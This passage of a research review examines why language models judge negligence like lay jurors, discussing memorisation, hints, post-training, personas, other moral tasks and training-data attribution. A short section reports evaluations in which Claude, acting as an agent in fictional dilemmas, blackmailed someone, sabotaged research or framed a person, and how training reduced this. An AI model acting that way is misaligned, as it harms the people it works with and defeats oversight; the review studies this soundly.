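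The reply is much weaker against a model that has memorised only the conclusion. Suppose a model always answers with a confidence of 7, so that "negligent" scores 18 and "not negligent" scores 3. If the percentage changes its verdict every time, the commonness effect is 15 points. To produce an effect of about 5 points, as in Jaeger's first experiment, the percentage would have to change the verdict only a third of the time. The conclusion that people are harsher when a precaution is common doesn't specify that proportion, and because sessions are separate, the model can't adjust its answers across them to match it. A model could therefore have memorised Jaeger's conclusion and still overshoot the published figure. Overshooting is common in simulations of this kind anyway, and GPT-4's predictions of the survey experiments were also systematically too large.

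The cost effect is better evidence against recall. According to Jaeger's abstract, cost never mattered, so a model that followed the abstract should have ignored cost. The February models responded strongly to cost, especially in default mode. They might have learned this from Jaeger's later experiments, in which cost did affect people's judgments. But the *Yale Law Journal* published those only in 2025, the year the models came out, so most of the models probably didn't have the published article in their training data.

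The August models' results on cost were closer to the abstract, but their commonness effect was weak, even though the article had been online for four years. Neither group of models behaved as if it had simply learned Jaeger's conclusion. It will be harder to rule this out for future models, because Arbel's paper, online since August 2025, describes the experiment and the human results.

### Responding to a hint

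None of this is evidence against the idea that the models were responding to hints. A model that treated every conspicuous figure in Jaeger's vignettes as a clue to the expected answer would respond to both commonness and cost, as the February models did. It wouldn't match the human effect sizes, because it wouldn't be drawing on human results.

Jaeger's participants saw the same facts, and some of them may also have been guessing what the experimenter wanted. But they didn't respond to every conspicuous number, because they ignored an 81-fold difference in cost in Experiment Two. The models responded strongly to a threefold difference, as we would expect if they were less selective about hints or if they were better at the calculation. The cost effect alone therefore can't show that hints were responsible.

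It is difficult to say when a mention of common practice is only a hint. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers added short cues meant to shift the blame, including social proof, the suggestion that other people agree or behave in the same way. They classed these cues as persuasion and required them to leave the core moral conflict intact. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered dilemmas and judged that the conflict was intact in all of them.

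In a negligence case, however, what other people do is legitimate evidence of how much care is reasonable. A model that gives harsher judgments when a vignette includes "90%" may be responding to social pressure or applying a sensible standard of care, and Jaeger's vignettes can't distinguish the two. New vignettes could make the hint less obvious by showing what others do through story details instead of a percentage.

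## The view that post-training and role-play shape the pattern

The explanations so far mostly concern the text models learned from in pretraining. But every model Arbel tested had also been through post-training, and in half of the sessions the model was playing a role. Either post-training or role-play could change how a model judges Dolman Transportation, whatever its pretraining text says about negligence.

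### How post-training could produce the pattern

Post-training could shape the pattern through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, or through preference optimisation, which trains it on raters' choices between answers. A rater who compares two answers about a badly burned motorist may prefer the one that dwells on what people could expect of the company and avoids putting a price on his injuries, because it sounds more considerate. If enough raters did this, a model could learn to stress common practice and play down cost even if it had learned about negligence only from economists. *Consistency Is Not Validity* warns of a similar risk in a 2026 paper on rewarding models for good moral arguments, where the training may select for how arguments sound.

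Raters may have less influence than this suggests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models through post-training and repeatedly asked them about topics such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change in the models' answers came early in supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the example answers. After training on real conversations with a chatbot, one Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral position on immigration, and most of that shift came in the first tenth of the training. When trained instead on machine-written instructions and answers, the same model became 15 points more likely to support immigration.

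Preference optimisation usually changed the models' positions much less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express nearly the same values. Exceptions included a 27-point rise in support for action on climate change under one method. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutral positions came from GPT-3.5, the cautious chatbot in the example conversations, so the way a model answers moral questions may come from another company's chatbot.

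Post-training can also teach a model a particular moral theory. In *MoralReason* (2025), a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, leaned towards virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it shows. Reinforcement learning moved it towards either utilitarianism, which judges by consequences, or deontology, which judges by duties. The change carried over to dilemmas unlike those in training, even though the test prompts named no moral theory.

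Cost could matter more after training that rewards correct step-by-step reasoning. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated too readily in economic games and responded little to incentives. The reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. This fits the large cost effects Arbel found in DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although playing a game for money is a different task from judging a stranger's carelessness.

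### Chat models compared with their base models

The best-known comparison on moral questions is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025). They studied omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In their first study, four chat models and 285 people answered 22 dilemmas, and the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

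The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures from a later study based on Reddit posts. Changing the question from whether it was wrong to do something to whether it was wrong not to do it shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

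To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version trained on psychology experiments, did not. Maier attributes the biases to training the model on what its developer and users considered good behaviour in a chatbot. This is fairly direct evidence that chat training can change moral judgments, though it comes from one family of models.

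Chat models differ in how much omission bias they show. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend waits for permission to put it down, and in the other, the friend will do so unless stopped. A model that answers "no" both times, neither giving permission nor stopping the friend, chooses inaction regardless of what happens to the deer. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this in 6% of pairs and Gemma 3 12B in 55%, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models in the same family did it less often. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 49% at 8 billion parameters to 11% at 70 billion. Lee and colleagues had chosen dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, and the bias was less common in a random sample.

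Jaeger's defendants were all accused of leaving out a precaution, so a model with these biases might judge them more leniently. Arbel's comparison between versions would not always cancel out this leniency, because the verdict is yes or no. Suppose a model internally scores the defendant's fault at 7 out of 10 when the precaution is common and 4 when it is rare. If it finds negligence at 5 or above, it finds only the first defendant negligent. If chat training lowers both scores by 3, to 4 and 1, the model clears both defendants and most of the commonness effect disappears. Chat training could therefore create or remove much of the effect without changing how the model treats common practice.

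In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report a much larger study of human behaviour in general. They collected transcripts of experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each person's actual answers. Base models predicted these answers better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training, but it has been growing. Among instruction-trained Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

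Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts and that training in reasoning replaces them with correct answers. If so, a base model might ignore the cost figures, as Jaeger's jurors did in 2021, while its post-trained version might use them. That could help explain why the cost effect was so much larger in Arbel's February models than in the August ones. It wouldn't explain why the commonness effect grew too, since no calculation gives the 90% figure more weight.

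Other work suggests that post-training modifies moral distinctions already present in base models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all seven base models it examined represented moral categories in ways that matched human labels. Post-training strengthened some of these representations and weakened others. This doesn't show that a base model would judge negligence as people do, because a model can represent moral categories that have little effect on its verdicts.

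Nobody appears to have given Jaeger's vignettes to a base model, although Arbel calls for such comparisons in a footnote. The base versions of Llama, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 that Binz and colleagues used are available, but the comparison is difficult because a base model has no chat format, so researchers must present the case as a document for it to complete. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) explains that this format measures chat models inaccurately, so it does not treat its own base-model figure as a validated comparison. A difference between the base and chat versions might come from the format rather than from moral judgment.

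### Training a character with reasons

Some developers go beyond rating answers and train a model to have a particular character. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a method in which researchers write a constitution, a list of principles for the character, and train the model to prefer answers that follow it. They then train the model on texts in which it reflects on its own character.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training carries over to new situations. They work at Anthropic, which has a constitution for its model Claude. In their tests, Claude acted as an agent in fictional dilemmas and had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time.

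Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations reduced its misbehaviour rate only to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and more examples lowered it to about 1%. Conversations in which Claude advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though Claude faced no temptation itself in them. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

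In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to behave best. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the text rather than just memorised it. The result also makes the contrast between reciting and absorbing a text less sharp, since a model can learn principles from documents and then act on them in situations the documents never mention.

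A model's judgment of a lorry accident could therefore come partly from training on quite different subjects. Claude wrote some of the example answers under an instruction to prioritise "established societal rules and norms", and the researchers removed that instruction before training. A model trained on such answers might give more weight to what most companies do. But the norms in those examples were mostly rules against things like deception and falsifying records, which are rather different from the fact that 90% of hauliers buy a safer truck. Arbel also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Anthropic began using the full set of methods with Claude Opus 4.5.

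The same research gives a reason to expect the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Few developers are likely to have trained their models on scenarios about burning barns and baldness cures, so post-training may not have changed the models' judgments of negligence much. Only comparing them with base models can show whether it did.

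### The low consent ratings

Arbel conjectures that the models gave such low consent ratings because developers had trained them to keep strict ethical boundaries, which would make them reluctant to say that a deceived customer consented. More generally, he writes that models have "institutional overlays" that distort the size of their ratings but preserve the direction.

Part of the evidence is that personas changed one distortion in the ratings but not the other. In default mode, about 73% of ratings of how much the lie about the points mattered were at the maximum of 7. Personas reduced this to about 42%, but they did not raise the consent ratings to human levels. Arbel infers that the two distortions have different origins, but acknowledges that the experiment can't identify the mechanism.

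The conjecture is reasonable, but a model could also give low ratings because it learned in pretraining that deception undermines consent, as Sommers's canonical view holds. If a base model gave ratings close to people's and its chat version gave much lower ones, post-training would be the likely cause. If both versions gave low ratings, Arbel's explanation would be wrong for that model.

### Several ways of judging in one model

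Arbel's reason for using personas is that models have learned both lay and expert ways of judging. This resembles a more general hypothesis, the Persona Selection Model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it as the view that models learn in pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, a model can simulate both an economist and a juror, and the prompt affects which one its answer resembles.

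Several findings fit this view. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude models answered "what do you think" and "what does Claude think" differently. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that models distinguish between what someone should do and what people would do, and that the gap varies with the type of post-training.

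The persona results for negligence fit too, since playing an ordinary person lowered the cost effect and raised the commonness effect. But they don't fit the simplest version of the idea, in which the lay way of judging is a copy of Jaeger's jurors. Suppose a share q of a model's answers come from a lay way of judging and the rest from an expert one. Each effect is then

q × (lay effect) + (1 − q) × (expert effect),

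and if personas only raise q, the two effects move along a straight line. Between default mode and personas, the cost effect fell by 2.34 points and the commonness effect rose by 1.21. Continuing along that line until the cost effect reaches the human figure of 1.11 gives a commonness effect of about 11.4, more than twice the human 4.98. This is a long extrapolation from averages over seven models. Still, it suggests that if personas select a lay way of judging, it is an exaggerated one.

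The shift may not reflect a separate way of judging. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A persona adds a whole paragraph of biography, and Arbel compared it only with an empty prompt. Binz and colleagues found that describing a participant's age, education and other traits hardly improved predictions of that person's answers. Personas could still make a model answer more like people in general, which is all Arbel needs, but there is little reason to think that the "Mary Alvarez" persona answers as a real person with her traits would.

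Speaking of "the model's" moral judgment without mentioning the prompt is therefore misleading. The persona answers are the relevant ones for estimating what jurors would think, even if they differ from the assistant's default answer. Somebody who asks a chatbot about their own conduct gets the default answer, in which cost counts for more. Attributing a single judgment to a base model is even less justified, because its answer depends on who seems to have written the document.

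### What post-training leaves unexplained

Cost mattered most in default mode, but it should have mattered least there if raters' preference for considerate answers had shaped the models' default judgments. Training in reasoning could explain this, but then one part of post-training explains the commonness effect and another explains the cost effect, and together they could explain almost any result.

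The similarity between models is also hard to explain on this view. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers weigh moral considerations differently, possibly because of their post-training. Yet all seven of Arbel's models judged more harshly when the precaution was common. Shared pretraining text is the simpler explanation, although developers may also train their models on similar example answers or on answers from the same chatbot. The conversations Bhatia and colleagues used, for example, were made with a chatbot's answers.

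Post-training also doesn't rule out Arbel's conclusion. If raters without legal training preferred answers that respected common practice, a model could have learned lay judgment from them instead of from internet arguments. The commonness effect would then be missing from the base model but still come from ordinary people.

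## Whether models judge like people on other moral questions

If models judge carelessness as people do because they have learned a general human moral sense, they should also resemble people on other moral questions. Questions where good consequences conflict with a norm are the most useful test, because cost and common practice can conflict in the same way in Jaeger's vignettes.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

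In the bystander version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man in front of the trolley. A utilitarian would sacrifice the one person in both cases. Most people find it acceptable to pull the lever but not to push the man.

In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave 41 dilemmas of this kind to three OpenAI models, at least 25 times each. They took the human answers from earlier experiments and from neal.fun, a website with a trolley game. On average, people sacrificed the smaller number 52% of the time, GPT-4 79% and the reasoning model o3-mini 76%. GPT-3.5's rate, calculated from the published totals, was about 54%, close to the human rate. But GPT-3.5 refused to choose in 24% of trials, and the researchers counted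 a refusal as a decision not to intervene.

How often people intervened in a given dilemma did not predict well how often the models did. GPT-4 did draw the usual human distinction between pulling the lever and pushing the man off the footbridge. It always pulled the lever but hardly ever pushed the man, declining to choose in half of the trials and leaving him alone in another 44%. But when a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting her organs, GPT-4 chose to kill her almost every time, while o3-mini refused in 72% of trials.

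The wording may have contributed to the organ result. To make the dilemmas comparable, the researchers added a closing sentence to those without a trolley, such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." The word "lever" may have triggered a model's usual trolley answer, which would be the kind of reliance on familiar wording that *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes.

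Engel and colleagues also asked the models what people would choose. The models underestimated how often people would refuse to sacrifice someone, and their own choices were even more utilitarian than those estimates. This is some evidence against the view that models have absorbed lay judgment, because they both mispredicted it and departed from it.

Instructions helped only in part. When told that human dignity rules out weighing lives against each other, o3-mini sacrificed the smaller number in only 13% of trials, but GPT-4 still did so in 70%. When told to balance dignity against the number of lives saved, o3-mini barely changed its answers, sacrificing the smaller number in 73% of trials.

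The final version of the study, published in 2026, adds four models from other companies. According to its abstract, as quoted in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo were strongly utilitarian. On negligence, Mistral Medium came closest to people. Nemo is much smaller than Medium, so the contrast proves little, but it doesn't suggest that a developer's success in one area carries over to another.

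Claude's answers may also partly reflect its developer's aims. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark in which recent Claude models were the most deontological, and Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. Anthropic wants Claude to have higher standards of honesty than most people. Training that makes a model more principled could therefore bring its answers to trolley problems closer to people's, even if the training isn't meant to make it imitate them.

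Other studies found models less willing to sacrifice anyone. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) report that both people and models tended to reject utilitarian solutions to complex dilemmas, but that personal framing affected the models more. The chat models Dolan describes favoured inaction more than people did. Models can therefore differ from people in either direction, depending on the model and the dilemmas.

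### Choosing who gets a kidney

A study of kidney allocation comes closer to Jaeger's design, because it varies several facts about each case and shows how much each one affects the choice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had nine models from 2024 and 2025 choose between two patients who needed the same kidney. They compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier experiments.

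When the patients differed in only one trait, the models mostly agreed with people. They favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models also preferred the patient with more family dependants, as most people did, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer.

The agreement weakened when traits conflicted. The researchers created eight imaginary patients by combining two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission). The models and 289 people judged all 28 pairs. Every model agreed with people about the two strongest and the two weakest candidates. But people generally treated age as more important than drinking, and many models did the reverse.

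Some models chose between patients based on a single trait. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People put age first too, but they could prefer an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

A small difference in how much each trait counts can change which patient is chosen. Suppose a scoring system gives 3 points for youth, 2 for light drinking and 2 for good health. A young patient with neither of the other advantages beats an old patient who has one of them, by 3 points to 2, but loses to an old patient who has both, by 3 to 4. If youth is worth 5 points instead, the young patient always wins. Both scoring systems favour youth, light drinking and good health, so Arbel's test of alignment, which checks only the direction of each preference, would not distinguish them.

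The models also did worse on cases that divide people. When one patient was better in every respect, more than 90% of people typically agreed on who should get the kidney, and the models made the same choice. In harder cases, most models often chose the patient whom most people rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and the hours a patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. These differences are hard to explain as a recital of official policy, since American rules for allocating kidneys give waiting time a large role.

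*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* similarly found that models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas were least stable in morally ambiguous cases. In 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same when the story was superficially reworded but changed when it was told from another point of view.

The models rarely showed indecision when choosing which patient should get a kidney. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the cases, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. Harvard's Ash Center describes similar behaviour in four models whose responses expressed conflict about ethical dilemmas but whose choices were sweeping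 and decisive.

In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), a Penn State article about the study, Hosseini suggests that people may flip a coin because they don't want to accept responsibility for the choice, so indecision isn't necessarily a sign of finer moral judgment. Indecision still matters for the negligence results, because a model that always answers with certainty moves further on Jaeger's scale when its verdict changes, even if its verdict changes no more often than people's do.

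Finally, the researchers trained four models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. After training, Qwen3-14B predicted 77% of the same people's other choices, up from 58%. A decision tree, a simple program that checks the patients' traits one at a time, reached 78% after being fitted to the same data. So a program that has no information about morality can match people's choices as well as a language model can. The improvement also shows that training on examples can easily change the weight a model gives to each trait, although the trained models still flipped coins mostly in the wrong cases.

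### How a high correlation can hide different sensitivities

Earlier research suggested that models judge much more like people. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's. They gave the model 16 rated examples, then had it rate 464 other scenarios, from yelling at a waiter to saving someone from a car.

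Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote". They suspected that moral judgments may be easy to predict when they depend on obvious features, such as an intentional act and a vulnerable victim. They expected models to match people less well when intuitions compete, and they already had two examples. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The kidney study supports their expectation.

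A correlation between a model's ratings and people's ratings across very different acts mostly measures whether the model separates trivial wrongs from terrible ones. Suppose people rate the blame for three careless acts from 0 to 20. Each act has two versions, one in which few others would have taken the precaution the person skipped and one in which most would have. The figures below are invented.

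| | Hose left across a path: few, most | Large dog left loose: few, most | Loaded gun left on a table: few, most | Commonness effect | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4, 6 | 10, 12 | 16, 18 | 2 | |
| Model A | 5, 5 | 11, 11 | 17, 17 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Model B | 2, 8 | 8, 14 | 14, 20 | 6 | 0.94 |
| Model C | 6, 4 | 12, 10 | 18, 16 | −2 | 0.92 |

Common practice doesn't affect model A's ratings. It affects model B's three times as strongly as people's and moves model C's in the wrong direction. All three models have correlations above 0.9, because the gun's rating is 12 points worse than the hose's, while common practice changes people's ratings by only 2 points. Model A has the highest correlation, even though common practice doesn't affect its ratings.

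Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This difference arises partly because an average over many people can take almost any value.

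In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) used four language models to repeat eight experiments designed to test particular explanations of human judgment. GPT-4 resembled people most, but its correlation with them ranged from 0.96 on deception to 0.58 on consent. The models often showed larger effects than people did, partly because their answers varied less, as Patel and colleagues later found for judgments of what amounts are reasonable.

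The consent experiment is especially relevant to the dispute over whether models recite texts. In its stories, someone agrees to a medical procedure, sex or a police search. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the validity of consent at 5.98 when the person thought the decision through, 6.38 when the person could have done so but didn't bother, and 4.78 when the person was incapable of it. Unlike people, the models rated consent as less valid when someone capable of thinking it through didn't do so.

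The models were closer here to the usual academic view, which Almeida and colleagues describe as requiring consent to be autonomous. This looks like the learned judgment that Arbel's explanation rules out. But a model could also reach it without academic texts, because it is intuitive that careful consent counts for more. All four models date from 2023, so newer ones may answer differently.

In an experiment on causation, the model whose ratings correlated best with people's missed a reversal in how people judge a rule-breaker. Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector, and in some versions the boss has forbidden Billy to be there. When the detector needs two people to trigger it, people rate Billy as more of a cause if he has broken the rule, but when one person is enough, they rate him as less of a cause. GPT-4 rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause in both cases, although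 its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with people's. Claude 2.1's correlation was about zero, but its ratings leaned in the same direction as people's in both cases.

In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare, and researchers estimated how much each of nine considerations, such as the number of lives, affected their choices. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* estimated the same nine effects for language models and measured how far each model's were from people's, with 0 meaning a perfect match. A GPT-4 version from January 2024 came closest, at 0.6. Most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models were further away, at 0.9 to 1.0.

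### How models respond to what others do

A descriptive norm is what people do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve of. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains that people tend to follow the descriptive norm when the two conflict. In one experiment, people littered more where there was already litter. If models have learned this tendency in general, telling them what others do should also affect how they judge littering or jumping a queue.

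Outside law, nobody appears to have varied how common an act is and collected models' moral ratings of it. There is good evidence that models can identify social norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that they predict everyday norms better than individual people typically do, but a model can predict a norm correctly and still give it little weight in its moral judgments. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* separates moral judgment from prediction by asking models both "Is it right to report?" and "Do people report?" about the same situation. However, the models have to predict what people do, whereas Jaeger's vignettes state it as a fact.

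The best support for Arbel outside law comes from *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024), which found that models' answers shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal, much as the amounts people considered reasonable did in Tobia's experiments. The shift appeared even for new concepts introduced in the prompt, so the models could not have remembered the answers. However, it did not always match the shift in people, and models that mix the average with the ideal when giving quantities may not do so when assigning blame.

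Studies of conformity test how other agents' answers affect a model's own. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B conformed 70% of the time when six other agents agreed with one another, but only 33% when the majority shrank to three. Results for other models were less regular. Under one procedure, Qwen2-72B's conformity rose from 30% to 40% when one of the six agents disagreed with the rest.

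A single ally can make models less likely to conform on moral questions too. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, four of the models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-3.7-Max, abandoned their initial answers to dilemmas less often when one of the three other agents agreed with them than when all three disagreed. One ally also reduces conformity in people, but people respond to each side's certainty as well as its size. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), people with a minority view were less likely to weaken it when their own side was at least as certain as the majority.

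Conformity of this kind may contribute to the commonness effect, but it is a response to other agents' opinions about the right answer, whereas the haulage companies in Jaeger's vignette only buy trucks. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes going along with a group to fit in from treating its answers as evidence. A model could give the same rating whether it treats the companies' purchases as evidence about which trucks are safe or sides with any large percentage, but only in the first case is it behaving much like a sensible juror.

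### One moral sense or separate patterns

The trolley and kidney results are evidence against a single human-like moral sense behind all of a model's judgments. Many of the departures from human judgment were consistent, so noise doesn't explain them well. But the negligence pattern could still have come from ordinary people. A model could give little weight to the prohibition on killing, which is the norm in a trolley problem, and a lot of weight to common practice, which is the norm in Jaeger's vignettes.

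People don't apply one moral rule to every case either. In the trolley problem, most accept pulling a lever to divert the trolley from five people toward one, but not pushing a man in front of it to save the five. In Jaeger's 2025 experiments, cost affected people's judgments of a farmer but had no significant effect when a company failed to put up a safety net. If people judge different kinds of cases partly by separate patterns, a model could have learned the pattern for carelessness well and the pattern for cases involving kidneys badly.

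If so, Arbel's explanation of the negligence results could still hold, but it would apply much more narrowly. A model's success in negligence cases about barns and trucks would then be little reason to trust its judgment of self-defence or consent. Almeida and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers assess models separately on each kind of judgment.

It also needs to predict where models will succeed, or it could fit any mixture of successes and failures. Models might do best where ordinary people have written the most about similar cases. This idea fits everyday carelessness better than kidney allocation. The trolley problem is harder to explain this way, because people have argued about it online for years and GPT-4 still misjudged what they would do.

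Two models appear in both the negligence and the kidney studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave cost more weight than common practice when judging negligence, unlike Jaeger's jurors, but it appears to be one of the two Gemini models that ranked the kidney patients in the same order as people did. DeepSeek R1, which also had an unusually large cost effect, chose by age every time it compared a younger and an older patient. These results fit separate patterns of judgment on each question better than one general moral sense, but two models are far too few to settle the matter.

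## Tracing the judgment to training texts and to the model's inner workings

The evidence so far about how models judge carelessness comes almost entirely from their answers. Researchers can also look for the causes more directly, by estimating which training texts led to an answer or finding the parts of the model that produce it. Nobody appears to have done either for negligence, but similar studies exist for other kinds of reasoning, including some moral judgments.

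Researchers need access to a model's parameters to use these methods, and for some they also need its training text. Outsiders have neither for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They would have to use an open model such as OLMo, whose developers publish both. They would first have to check that it shows the commonness and cost effects.

### Estimating the influence of each document

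The ideal way to find out whether a document mattered would be to train the model again without it. Nobody can afford to do that for every document, so influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which for a training document z and an answer q is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the model's error in predicting a text. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error on the document z, and ∇L(q) does the same for the answer q. H describes how the average training error curves around the model's final parameters, and its inverse corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others. The score is high when the changes that help the model predict the document also help it predict the answer.

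Applied to the verdict "negligent" in the truck case, the formula would mostly find documents that make the model harsher in general. The commonness effect is a difference between two versions of the case, so researchers should trace that difference instead. Let s(90%) be how strongly the model favours "negligent" when 90% of companies would have bought the safer trucks, and s(10%) the same when 10% would have. If I(z, s) is the estimated amount that document z adds to s, its influence on the commonness effect is

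I(z, s(90%)) − I(z, s(10%)).

A document that raises both scores equally drops out of the ranking. The top-ranked documents might then be jury instructions, treatises or accounts of quarrels between neighbours. Sindlinger and colleagues similarly contrast a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one.

The closest result on values concerns animal welfare. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examined a model trained on 236 documents, some containing Wikipedia edits by animal advocates. It used MAGIC, a method that traces each document's influence through all of training. On 80 questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all advocates' edits in each of five training runs, which used different document orders. On general questions about the same subjects, the edits made up about half of the top ten, as expected by chance.

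So attribution can find the source of a value judgment among a few hundred documents. But a judgment about carelessness learned in pretraining could come from millions of documents, each with a tiny effect.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied influence functions to much larger models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents that demonstrated a procedure tended to influence answers to many different reasoning questions, while answers to factual questions were influenced by separate documents. This suggests a way to test whether the cost effect is mostly arithmetic. If it is, worked calculations on many subjects should be influential, and the same ones should influence the judgments about both the trucks and the barn. If the model is reciting economics, texts about the Hand formula should be the most influential.

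The scores are only rough estimates, because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which developers rarely achieve. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets a score as the model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight, rather than a direct prediction of what retraining without it would do. Scores for single documents can also miss the effect of a group. Thousands of court opinions repeat the phrase "ordinary care", so removing one would change almost nothing, even if the model had learned its standard entirely from those opinions.

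Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence functions against retraining. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and tested whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact itself.

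Earlier studies they describe had mixed results too. In one, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. In another, a simple keyword search found such documents better than an influence method did. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on several tasks and found that none was best on all of them. An influence ranking for negligence would therefore give researchers a list of candidate texts, which they would still have to test by retraining.

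### Searching the training text

A simpler approach is to look for the model's words in its training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens of OLMo's training text within seconds. The tool shows exact matches that are long, unusual and relevant to the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example in which a model was asked for a short story in Chinese about a girl who loves reading. Part of the answer, about a little princess with a pet fox, appeared word for word in the pretraining text.

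Such a search would be most useful for checking contamination. Anyone could look for sentences from Jaeger's vignettes or abstract in OLMo's training text. If the sentences were absent and OLMo still showed the commonness effect, memorising them could not explain it, although the training text might still contain a paraphrase of the conclusion.

The search would show much less about where a verdict came from. An answer such as "Negligent, confidence 7" is too short to trace. A longer answer might match a state's jury instructions, but the model could have reached its verdict in some other way and then added legal language to justify it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' explanations are often rationalisations produced after the fact.

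### Training with and without legal and economic text

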